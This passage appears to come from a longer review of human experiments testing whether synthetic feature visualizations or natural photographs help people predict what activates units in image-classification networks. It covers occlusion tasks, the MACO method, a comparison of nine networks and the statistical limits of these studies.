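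Comments from reviewers and audiences led the same group to design a second task, in which the two options are versions of a single photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned in 2021 that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when that cause disappears. Synthetic images should have an advantage over photographs in this task, because a dog's eye and face nearly always occur together in photographs, while a synthetic image might show just the eye.

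The researchers made each pair of queries as follows.

1. Take one of the photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Place a square patch of 90 × 90 pixels on it, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The patch covers about a sixth of the picture.
3. Compute the unit's activation for every possible position of the patch.
4. Keep the version with the lowest activation and the version with the highest.

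The participant sees both versions next to nine reference images and has to pick the one that activates the unit more. In an invented example, a photograph of a parrot produces an activation of 3.0, which falls to 1.1 with the patch over the wing and to 2.9 with the patch over a corner of the sky. The version with the covered sky is therefore the correct answer. Both versions contain the same branch and background, so recognizing the type of scene is no longer enough.

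A grey-brown square could confuse the network so much that its response would be a poor guide to how it handles normal photographs. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels for the covered and uncovered versions. The two sets shared at least one label in 97.8% of cases. This is a lenient test, but the patches evidently didn't confuse the network that much. The query also rarely had the same ImageNet label as the references, so participants could not simply match categories.

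The experiment used 18 of the random units from Experiment I, two from each block, and five types of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the square region that activates the unit most
- no references at all

Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk completed each condition, and each worker did 18 main trials. They saw only maximally activating references and got feedback only during practice. Each unit had ten different pairs of queries, and five people per condition saw each pair.

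Workers answered correctly in 60 ± 3% of trials without references, 67 ± 4% with synthetic images (68% in the abstract), and between 66% and 67% with the other three types of reference. Accuracy was significantly higher with each of the four types than without references, but did not differ significantly between types.

Inattentive workers don't explain these low scores. The two first authors did all the trials and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, although they had designed the task and had seen the same photographs repeatedly. The workers also took longer when they had references, between about four and nine seconds per trial across the conditions, so they presumably looked at the references.

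### What the equal scores mean

Photographs had an advantage over synthetic images in the first task (Experiment I), but not in the second, an occlusion task in which both queries showed the same scene. Similar scenes may explain the whole advantage, but the second task also left much less room for one to appear. In Experiment I, photographs raised accuracy from about 50% to 92%, or 42 points, and synthetic images gave about three quarters of that gain. In the occlusion task, photographs raised accuracy by about 7 points. If synthetic images had again given three quarters of the gain, the two conditions would have differed by only 2 points. With margins of error of 3 to 4 points on each score, the occlusion experiment would probably not detect a difference smaller than about 5 points.

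The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a much better causal understanding than photographs do, but weak evidence that the two are equally good.

The blurred photographs are perhaps the most informative condition. They show people which part of each reference the unit responds to, for example the bird rather than the branch. Blurring did not help a lot, so the difficulty must come at least partly from something other than the number of things in ordinary photographs, such as units that respond to several unrelated things, or the queries.

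The queries certainly varied in difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much the position of the patch matters with

relative difference = (*a*_high − *a*_low) / *a*_original

where *a*_high and *a*_low are the activations of the two covered versions and *a*_original is the activation of the untouched photograph. The invented parrot has a relative difference of (2.9 − 1.1) / 3.0 = 0.6. In the experiment this value varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was larger. Accuracy also differed much more between units than between types of reference. Most units were near or slightly above chance, one was clearly below it, and a few were easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. If the activation barely depends on where the patch is, a wrong answer is a small mistake, but the score counts it like any other.

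The patch also limits what a correct answer can prove. A square over a parrot's wing hides both the feathers and much of the bird, so participants who believe the unit detects birds would make the same choice as those who believe it detects feathers. A patch 40% as wide as the picture can rarely hide a dog's eye without also hiding much of its face. The task therefore tests whether people know roughly where the cause is, but not whether they know exactly what it is. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit its precision, and they suggest more complex interventions for future work.

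### Guessing without references

People without references still scored 60%, so the pictures themselves contained clues. To find out which, Zimmermann and colleagues tried four rules that ignore the unit completely:

- The centre rule assumes that important things are in the middle, so it picks the version whose patch is further from the centre.
- The object rule picks the version in which the most prominent object is more visible. Three of the authors judged this by eye.
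- The variance rule picks the version whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. It measures this by the standard deviation of the covered pixels.
- The saliency rule uses DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in an image, and picks the version whose patch hides less of what attracts attention.

The object and variance rules did best, at 63% each. They scored higher than people without references and only about 4 points lower than people with them. A rule that just avoids covering detailed areas therefore does nearly as well as people with references, without using any information about the unit.

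In about a third of the trials (58 of 180), the authors could not decide on a main object, and the analysis used random choices there. The 63% is the average of the three authors' separate scores. A majority vote of the three would score 70%, higher than the workers achieved with any type of reference, but the comparison would be unfair because the workers answered alone and combining several people's answers usually cancels some of their errors.

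Accuracy alone cannot show whether people were using one of these rules, since two people can both score 65% and get different trials right. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore measured how often two participants, or a participant and a rule, chose the same picture. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*_observed − *p*_chance) / (1 − *p*_chance)

Here *p*_observed is the share of trials with the same choice, and *p*_chance is the share expected if the two chose independently. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest kappa in this experiment was about 0.40, which corresponds to the same choice in 70% of trials if chance agreement is 50%.

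Participants agreed most with the saliency rule, even though it was not among the most accurate, and least with the centre rule. They seem to have relied partly on what caught their eye in the queries. Those who saw photographs as references, alone or mixed with synthetic images, agreed with each other more than those who saw only synthetic images. The researchers think this is because people are more used to photographs and pick up the same information from them.

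Mixing photographs and synthetic images also worked no better than using either alone, which is some evidence against the idea that they complement each other. But there was so little room for improvement that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

### How a network processes synthetic images

Synthetic images may be less helpful because the network does not process them like photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception V1. They used units in the output layer because each is meant to respond to a known class, such as cats. If a synthetic image for the cat unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

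For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that two images produced, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ. This is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They then put the result on a scale between two reference points:

similarity = (ρ_synthetic − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

ρ_same compares photographs of the same class, ρ_different compares photographs of different classes, and ρ_synthetic compares photographs of a class with its synthetic image. A value of 1 means that the synthetic cat resembles a photographed cat as much as two photographed cats resemble each other. A value of 0 means that it resembles a photographed cat no more than a photographed aeroplane does.

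The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

This conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. A synthetic image can differ from photographs in fine texture and colour, which dominate the early layers, but still contain the shape that the output unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues accept that differences in low-level features would be fine, but they point out that the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, which is a real problem for the method. However, they tested only one visualization method on output units, and people in the forced-choice task did learn something about intermediate units in the same network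 from the same kind of image. "Explains only part of it" would fit both findings better than "does not explain".

*Don't trust your eyes* also contains a mathematical argument about how much anybody can learn from a unit's extremes. Treat a unit as a function *f* that gives every possible image an activation. Ideally, feature visualization finds the image with the highest activation and the image with the lowest. Somebody who knows these two images and their activations, *f*_max and *f*_min, can always predict the halfway point for every other image. That prediction is never wrong by more than

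(*f*_max − *f*_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error if all one knows is that *f* is a neural network. For any such function, there is another that has the same two extreme images and activations but differs enough on other images that the prediction fails. The two images also cannot guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Participants in a forced-choice trial make a similar decision.

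Stronger assumptions about *f* help little. The result still holds if *f* is piecewise linear or always increases with its inputs. Limiting how quickly the activation can change between similar images helps with the easier question, but only if the limit is strict. Among the function types studied, exact prediction is possible only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number.

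A method can be useful without the kind of guarantee the proof concerns. People scored between 65% and 82% with synthetic images, so real units are evidently not as difficult as the worst functions in the proof. People also assume that images that look alike to them will usually activate a unit to a similar degree, an assumption the proof leaves out.

The same argument applies to photographs, because the top nine are the extremes of *f* over a collection of images and also do not determine how the unit responds to everything else. The proof is a reason to be careful with extreme images of any kind, but it does not explain why photographs work better than synthetic images. The similarity test gives a more plausible explanation, since the photographs at least produce activity like that of other photographs.

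Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose synthetic images show patterns unrelated to what the units respond to in photographs, with almost no change in accuracy. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also recommend combining it with other methods, including photographs from the dataset, and running their similarity test on new visualization methods.

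### Tests of newer visualization methods

Every result so far concerns synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. Images made with another method might explain units better, a possibility Borowski and colleagues left open. The 2017 method also tends to produce images full of fine, meaningless detail when applied to newer networks.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, proposed a method called MACO to fix this. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs, and changes only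 the phases φ to raise the activation:

**x** = 𝓕⁻¹(*r* · e^(*i*φ))

Here *r* is the fixed set of average magnitudes, and 𝓕⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves up into an image. The optimization can no longer fill the picture with fine detail, because the fine waves can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph. MACO can also mask the image so that the parts that mattered least during the optimization are transparent.

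To test whether this helps people, Fel and colleagues used a version of the occlusion task. They recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed data from 174. Each person saw reference images from the older method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no references. The references were shown in a grid of four. The study tested 19 output units, for classes such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, in each of three networks (the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer), which made 57 trials per person.

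The researchers ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the patches as in the 2021 experiment. Participants who saw no references were right 83% of the time, compared with 60% in 2021. In these trials the harmless patch often lay on the background, which made the answer obvious. The units probably contributed as well. The activation of a peacock unit usually depends on the peacock being visible, which people can guess without studying the unit. For the main study, the researchers moved the harmless patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

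Fel and colleagues analysed the results in log-odds. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A difference of *d* in log-odds multiplies the odds by e^*d*. The last column of the table shows the accuracy each condition would have if people without references were right 60% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

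| References | Log-odds compared with no references | Odds multiplied by | Illustrative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Older method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than the older method and than no references. People did slightly worse with the mask than without it, but the difference was not significant. They found the transformer harder to predict than either convolutional network.

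The 2021 and 2023 studies agree fairly well that the older method helps a little. Its estimated effect was almost the same in both, multiplying the odds by about 1.3 or 1.4, which in 2021 was a rise from 60% to 67%. The improvement over no references was significant in 2021, but in 2023 it was not significant after a correction for several comparisons. Fel and colleagues conclude from the 2023 result that the older method does not help people understand deeper models.

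The 17 exclusions are a weakness. Fel and colleagues removed these people because they scored significantly below chance in the main task, which means about 21 or fewer correct answers out of 57. Only about 3% of people who guess would score that low, so most of the 17 probably misunderstood the question or followed a rule that was consistently wrong. Removing people for low scores raises the average of whichever condition they were in. Separate catch trials would have been a better way to find people who were not doing the task properly.

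A bigger limitation is the choice of output units. Participants who recognize a peacock in the synthetic image can look for the version that shows more of the peacock. The study shows that MACO's images make the class easier to recognize, or at least point people to the right part of the picture. It doesn't show whether they would help with a unit in the middle of a network, which has no name. The study also had no photograph condition, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

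Making synthetic images more natural may also obscure some of what a unit responds to. When Fel and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, the images became less like photographs of the class but activated the output unit more strongly. They note that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal oddities in a model, such as reliance on an irrelevant detail. If a unit for boots responds partly to a strange texture, that texture might not appear in images from a method that favours realistic boots.

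*VITAL* (2025) describes a newer method and a user study of 58 people that did include units inside the network. In one task, participants rated how well a synthetic image reflected a given word. In another, they rated how well the synthetic images for an inner unit reflected photographs that activate it strongly. In both tasks, the new method produced about ten times as many images that scored high (4 or 5) as competing methods did. In a third task, participants described a synthetic image in their own words, and their descriptions were closer to the correct class when the image came from the new method. The new method also performed best in a further study that followed earlier protocols and gave participants a simpler choice between options.

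However, the ratings for inner units measure how closely a synthetic image resembles the top-ranked photographs, and don't test prediction. If resemblance is the standard, the photographs themselves would get a perfect score. For the feather detector, an image of a whole bird on a branch might well get a higher rating than a patch of feathers, although the feathers activate the unit.

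## Nine networks compared

The 2020 and 2021 experiments tested units from only one network, GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Much larger and more accurate networks existed by 2023, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran the forced-choice task on nine networks to test whether people understand the units of newer networks any better.

They had two reasons to think so. Earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps by relying on features that people also use. Larger networks also have more units, so they should need less superposition, and each unit could respond to fewer unrelated things.

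### What the nine networks vary

| Question | Networks |
|---|---|
| Does size matter? | All nine, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Do width and depth matter? | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Does the type of building block matter? | ViT-B/32 (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a recent convolutional network) |
| Does the amount of training data matter? | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B/32 and CLIP ViT-B/32 |
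| Does adversarial training matter? | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

WideResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with more channels per layer, and DenseNet-201 has many more layers than ResNet-50. The two CLIP networks were trained on 400 million images with captions, while the standard ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to small image changes designed to cause errors by including such changes in the training images.

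Most of the networks compared here differ in more than one way. CLIP training teaches a network to match images with captions rather than to name objects, so a difference between ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 could come from the task as well as the amount of data. ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-B differ in much more than their building blocks. ResNet-50 and its robust version make the cleanest comparison, but they are only one pair.

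In most of the convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from convolutional layers, normalization layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of skip connections (which add a block's input to its output). In GoogLeNet, they used only the last layers of each block, to match the earlier experiments. In the transformers, they used only the feedforward layers.

### Scores with photographs

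With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on all nine networks. No network beat GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse than it. Zimmermann and colleagues present the individual scores in a chart and not as numbers, but Colin and colleagues give two of them, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. (They also argue that this order reverses after a correction for what people can work out without useful maximally activating references.)

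Zimmermann and colleagues compared the networks with a Conover test, which ranks the units of all the networks together by score and checks whether two networks differ in average rank. Because they tested 36 pairs, they applied the Holm correction, which requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/36 (about 0.0014), the next smallest below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. Only a few pairs differed significantly.

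The researchers' descriptions of this result don't quite agree. The paper reports no "practically relevant" differences between any of the networks. The summary on Zimmermann and colleagues' project page makes the stronger claim that "none of these design choices have any significant effect", although a few pairs of networks did differ significantly. The same page describes GoogLeNet as more interpretable than the other eight networks, and the abstract suggests that interpretability may have got worse in newer designs, which is hard to reconcile with design making no difference.

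GoogLeNet's good result could partly reflect the choice of layers, since it was the only convolutional network without units from normalization layers. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used an automated score to survey 835 networks and found that normalization layers score slightly lower than convolutional ones. But GoogLeNet still came first in that survey, which covered nearly all of its layers, so the choice of layers is probably not the main explanation.

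### How large a difference could the study have missed?

A confidence interval is more informative here than a verdict of "not significant", because it shows which differences the data still allow. If the scores of units within a network have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the researchers' pilot study, the difference between two networks with 84 units each has a standard error of

√(2 × 15² / 84) ≈ 2.3 points

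and a 95% interval extends about 4.5 points in each direction. ResNet-50 scored three points higher than ViT-B/32, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.5 points in favour of ViT-B/32 to 7.5 points in favour of ResNet-50.

The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 10 points would be practically relevant. The interval for this pair excludes 10 points, so the claim of no practically relevant difference is well supported. But the interval includes differences of five or even seven points, so the result doesn't establish that there is no difference at all. By the same calculation, if a larger network scores no higher than GoogLeNet, a true advantage of more than 4.5 points is unlikely, but an advantage of two or three points is quite possible.

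Whether two or three points matter depends on how much networks vary. In the automated survey, the average scores of the 835 networks lie between about 0.80 and 0.91. If human scores have a similar range, a study designed to detect differences of 10 points can do little more than separate the very best networks from the very worst. More accurate networks also tended to have lower scores in the survey, but this trend did not appear among the nine networks with photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues themselves describe the earlier comparison as a "noisy average over a few units".

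A second limit is that the study has only nine networks on which to base a general claim about scale. Testing a thousand units in each would give very precise scores for those nine, but would not show whether the next large network follows the same pattern. The largest has 89 million parameters, which was already modest in 2023, when a vision transformer with 22 billion existed. Outsiders could not test that network because its developers had not released the weights. Zimmermann and colleagues think, given the trends in their data, that larger networks would be unlikely to change the results much. They may be right, but this means extrapolating to a network about 250 times as large as any they tested.

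### Accuracy and human-like decisions

The nine networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranges from about 60% to about 85%. When the reference images were photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship between a network's accuracy and its interpretability score.

They also compared the scores with a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely their decisions match people's, including on distorted images. Again, the more human-like networks were no easier to understand. This counts against the first argument for scale, that networks which decide more like people should have units that people understand more easily. The argument may fail because two systems can make similar decisions with quite different internal parts.

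With only nine networks, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. Colin and colleagues also found no significant link with accuracy, but they compared only six networks, all transformers. One of their measures had a correlation of −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy, which is fairly strong but far from significant (*p* = 0.21). Neither study can rule out that interpretability falls somewhat as accuracy rises.

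### Synthetic images beyond GoogLeNet

Researchers had mostly developed feature visualization on GoogLeNet, so the usual settings suited that network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings did not transfer well to other networks, and that the best values could differ even between two units in the same layer. Using the same settings for all nine networks would have put some at an unfair disadvantage.

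The two settings that mattered most were the number of optimization steps and the weight of a diversity term, which rewards images in a set for differing from each other. The term is meant to keep a unit that responds to several things from getting nine pictures of just one. A high weight produces more varied images but makes it harder to raise the activation. The researchers set both settings automatically.

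1. Run at least 2,500 steps, and stop once the average size of the gradient starts to rise again.
2. Make images without the diversity term and check that they activate the unit more strongly than any photograph does.
3. Add the diversity term with a weight of 1, and multiply the weight by 10 until the images no longer activate the unit as strongly as the best photograph.
4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, in six steps, for the largest weight that still works.

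Each round of image generation took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics processor. The resulting images are as varied as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

Photographs were clearly more helpful than synthetic images in all seven convolutional networks, so the result extends beyond GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic images for the transformers because the usual method did not produce coherent ones. Other researchers' method for transformers did produce recognizable images, but one of its steps adds large amounts of noise. Zimmermann and colleagues objected that this amounts to a random search for activating images, and when they reduced or removed the noise, the images became unintelligible.

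The robust ResNet-50 did much better with synthetic images than the standard version, and significantly better than every other network except GoogLeNet. Researchers had expected this because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the tiny pixel changes that otherwise fill synthetic images with noise, which forces the optimization to produce something more visible. Photographs still worked far better than synthetic images for the robust network, so meaningless pixel patterns are part of the problem with feature visualization but probably not all of it.

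With synthetic images, scores fell as a network's ImageNet accuracy rose. The more accurate networks may be harder to understand, or the method of generating the images may suit them less. Others had refined that method on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted only its two most important settings. Photographs need no such settings, and scores with them did not fall, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

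Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether people understand the same units well from photographs and from synthetic images. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.46 in WideResNet-50, 0.37 in GoogLeNet, 0.31 in ConvNeXt-B and 0.27 in the robust ResNet-50. These four correlations were significant. In the other three networks, the correlation was between 0.11 and 0.18.

These correlations are low partly because each unit's score comes from only 30 answers. According to the 2024 paper, the resulting noise would limit even a perfect predictor of the units' true scores to a correlation of about 0.82 with the measured scores. Two separate measurements of the same units would then correlate at about 0.82², or 0.67. Compared with 0.67, a correlation of 0.46 is fairly strong, but 0.11 is still close to zero.

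### Early and late layers

Later layers respond to more complex things than early ones, so a unit's position might affect how easy it is to understand. To test this, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores within each layer and correlated the averages with the layers' positions.

Only the two CLIP networks showed a significant correlation between layer depth and ease of understanding, 0.64 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.39 for CLIP ResNet-50. In the other seven networks, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.28. The researchers concluded that training on very large datasets might make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder. The CLIP networks had average scores similar to the rest, so if their later layers were easier to understand than those of other networks, their early layers would have to be harder.

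Each CLIP network had a higher correlation than its ImageNet-trained counterpart, but neither difference is statistically significant. For ViT-B/32, the correlation was 0.64 with CLIP training and 0.26 with ImageNet training. A transformer of this type has 12 blocks with two feedforward layers each, so each correlation probably uses about 24 layers. With so few layers, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The difference between the two ResNets (0.39 against 0.16) is also at most 1.6 standard errors, even if each of the 84 units came from a different layer. Both differences are in the same direction, which makes the effect more believable than either pair alone would.

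The lack of an effect in the other seven networks is also uncertain. Deep networks have so many layers that a sample of 84 units includes only one or two from many of them, so the averages for those layers are noisy. In the automated survey, which used every unit, scores rose with depth through most of the network.

### Less extreme queries

The 80% average may overstate how well people understand most units, because the task used the easiest possible queries, which were photographs from the very ends of a unit's ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme queries, but kept the reference images at the ends of the ranking. The ranks in this table are based on the roughly 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet training set.

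| Difficulty | Source of the maximally activating query | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | top of the ranking | 200 or better |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

The minimally activating queries moved towards the middle of the ranking in the same way.

Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply at the medium level and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. The researchers tested synthetic images only for ResNet-50 and at only one harder level, where accuracy fell almost to chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was the medium or the hard level. People who can recognize the photographs that activate a unit most strongly evidently know much less about how it responds to other photographs.

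Zimmermann and colleagues find the size of the drop striking because they consider the medium task only slightly harder. The change looks small in percentiles, but a query at the 99th percentile has about 12,800 photographs above it, while an easy query has at most 200. A photograph at rank 12,800 may contain the relevant feature only faintly or in a corner. This makes the sharp drop less surprising but no less important, since nearly all the images a network processes are less extreme than that one.

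The researchers meant to use the same 80 units at every level, but by mistake only 63 were the same. When they repeated the analysis with just these 63, accuracy still declined rapidly, so the mistake does not explain the result.

For almost all units, people did best in the easy task and worst in the hard one, but some units' scores dropped much more than others. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the size of the drop was not strongly correlated with a unit's easy score, and conclude that units that are easy to understand in the easy task are not necessarily so in a harder one. This is true of individual units, but easy scores can still help predict harder ones. If the drop were unrelated to the easy score, a group of units that scored 10 points above average in the easy task would still score about 10 points above average in the harder one. Some of the change in the units' ranking is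 also noise, because two runs of the same easy task would not rank them identically.

### Is the harder task fair?

The researchers considered an objection to their experiment. If a unit responds very strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another, the reference images would show only the first kind, while a harder query might show the second. Participants would then fail because they had seen no examples of the second kind.

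Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the distribution of such a unit's activations should have more than one peak, including a small separate one for the images that activate it most. They plotted the distributions of 15 random units, and each had a single peak and declined smoothly towards the ends. They therefore expect the harder queries to involve the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

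This argument is not sufficient because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder task used the two ResNets. More fundamentally, a single peak in a unit's response strength does not mean that the response has a single visual cause.

A simple invented unit shows why. Suppose that 5% of photographs contain feathers, and that their activations follow a normal distribution with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 95% contain no feathers, and their activations depend on how much leafy texture they contain, with an average of 0 and the same standard deviation. The distribution over all photographs is

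*f*(*a*) = 0.05 · φ(*a* − 2) + 0.95 · φ(*a*)

where *a* is the activation and φ is the standard normal density. Two normal distributions of equal width always merge into a single peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, so a plot of this unit's activations would look just like the ones the researchers found.

The share of photographs at activation *a* that contain feathers is 0.05 · φ(*a* − 2) / *f*(*a*). Among photographs extreme enough for the easy task, the share is about 99%, so nearly all the reference images and easy queries would show feathers. At the 99th percentile the share is 72%, at the 95th it is 26%, and at the 85th it is 7%. A participant who had correctly learned from the references that the unit responds to feathers would see no feathers in most hard queries and would have to guess.

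Real units may not behave like this one. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and a plot of activation strength can't show how many things a unit responds to. Finding out would require looking at the images themselves, for example by asking people whether photographs from the 95th percentile show the same thing as those at the top. Another option would be to draw the references from the same percentile as the queries. If accuracy recovered, the problem would be the use of extreme images to explain moderate responses. If it stayed low, the unit's moderate responses would be hard to understand even with relevant examples.

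The result still has value despite this objection. In practice, researchers who want to know what a unit does look at its top images and then assume they know how it behaves in general. The harder task shows that this assumption is often wrong, but it can't show whether the unit itself is hard to understand or whether nine extreme photographs are a poor summary of something people could understand.

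### The dataset and the search for predictors

The nine networks had similar average scores, but scores varied widely between units within each network. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to know why, and whether a computer could predict which units people will understand. They released their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* so that others could work on these questions too. The dataset contains the participants' responses, along with the queries and reference images for 767 units, so researchers can test an automated measure on the same images people saw.

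The researchers hoped that a reliable automated measure would eventually let developers train networks to be more interpretable. They did not set a fixed split between training and test data, because the right split depends on the measure's purpose. A measure meant for new networks must be tested on networks that were not used to develop it, while a measure for a single network only needs to be tested on new units.

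Zimmermann and colleagues tried three simple predictors of the units' scores. Local contrast measures how unevenly a unit's response is spread over the image, since a response concentrated in one place might be easier to spot. They calculated it only for the convolutional networks. The other two predictors measure sparseness, because a unit that rarely responds might be detecting something specific. One is the average share of positions in an image where the activation is zero or negative, and the other is the share of images where this is true of every position. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the units' scores for photographs.

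| Network | Local contrast | Sparseness by position | Sparseness by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| DenseNet-201 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.24 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| ViT-B/32 | – | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | – | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

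Contrast clearly failed to show the positive relationship the researchers expected. Five of the seven correlations are negative, including the only significant one (ResNet-50, *p* = 0.03).

Units that are inactive for most images seem to be slightly easier to understand, so the paper's conclusion that sparseness has no meaningful relationship with interpretability is too pessimistic. Five of the 18 correlations for sparseness have a *p*-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. The strongest, 0.40 for CLIP ResNet-50, would remain significant after correcting for all 25 correlations in the table. Eight of the nine correlations for sparseness by image are positive, and the average of all nine is 0.18. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the variation, which is far too little to predict a particular unit's score.

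The failure of contrast is harder to explain, because Colin and colleagues found in 2026 that a similar property was strongly related to interpretability. Across six transformers, people tended to understand features better in networks whose features respond in small, confined regions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99 depending on the measure of understanding. But six networks is a small sample, and averages over whole networks can be strongly related even when the scores of individual units are not. Colin and colleagues also studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and gave participants different tasks.

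The two studies also measured concentration differently, which may matter. Colin and colleagues used the nine images that activate each feature most, which participants saw. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the contrast over ImageNet's validation photographs, most of which barely activate a given unit. Their contrast values range up to about 1 in some networks and above 1,000 in GoogLeNet, which suggests that the measure depends on the size of a unit's activations as well as their location. If so, a unit with large activations spread over half the image could get a higher contrast than one with weak activations confined to a small area. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether people find it easier to understand units that respond in one place.

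## Minimally activating images and answering by elimination

Most of the scores so far come from trials with two blocks of reference images, one from each end of a unit's ranking. People usually describe a unit by what activates it, but a participant can answer correctly without knowing this, by noticing that one query resembles the minimally activating block and choosing the other. If participants reach many correct answers this way, they understand units less well than a score of 80% suggests.

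### Four displays

In interviews after Experiment I, a few participants told Borowski and colleagues that comparing the two blocks was a crucial clue, because the choice was trivial once they had spotted the minimally activating query. The researchers call this shortcut the "exclusion criterion", and the participants' remarks led them to vary the display in Experiment II.

The researchers compared four displays: one maximally activating image, nine maximally activating images, one image from each end of the ranking, and nine images from each end. Each of the 23 participants did 20 main trials per display with photographs as references and another 20 with synthetic images, so the accuracy for each display and image type comes from 460 answers. They rotated four sets of 20 units among the displays so that no one display got the easiest units.

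With a single maximally activating image, participants were right in 73 ± 4% of trials when it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% when it was synthetic (65% in the abstract). With nine maximally and nine minimally activating images, they were right in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, the scores already given for Experiment II. Borowski and colleagues show the accuracies for the other two displays only in a chart, but they report that adding minimally activating images and showing nine images instead of one both tended to help, especially with photographs.

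The 18-point gain with photographs combines these two changes, so only part of it comes from the minimally activating images. Elimination also can't fully explain people's accuracy, because people who saw a single maximally activating photograph and no minimally activating references still scored 73%.

The larger display raised sensitivity (*d*′) from 0.87 to 1.90 with photographs, but only from 0.51 to 0.82 with synthetic images. Elimination may be one reason for this difference. A minimally activating photograph can resemble the minimally activating query because both come from the bottom of the same ranking. A synthetic image that lowers the activation usually looks much less like a photograph. The lead for photographs grew from 9 points with one image to 19 points with the full display, and some of this increase may come from easier elimination rather than a better grasp of what activates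 the unit.

Minimally activating images can also mislead. Borowski and colleagues describe a trial in which the correct query was a frog. The maximally activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, while the minimally activating ones contained eyes and limb-like shapes, so the frog could have matched either set. Each participant saw different queries for this unit, and eight of ten still answered correctly with synthetic references. The researchers describe some of the easiest units as opposites, such as dogs against humans or food against cats, where both sets apparently had a clear theme.

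### Replacing the maximally activating images

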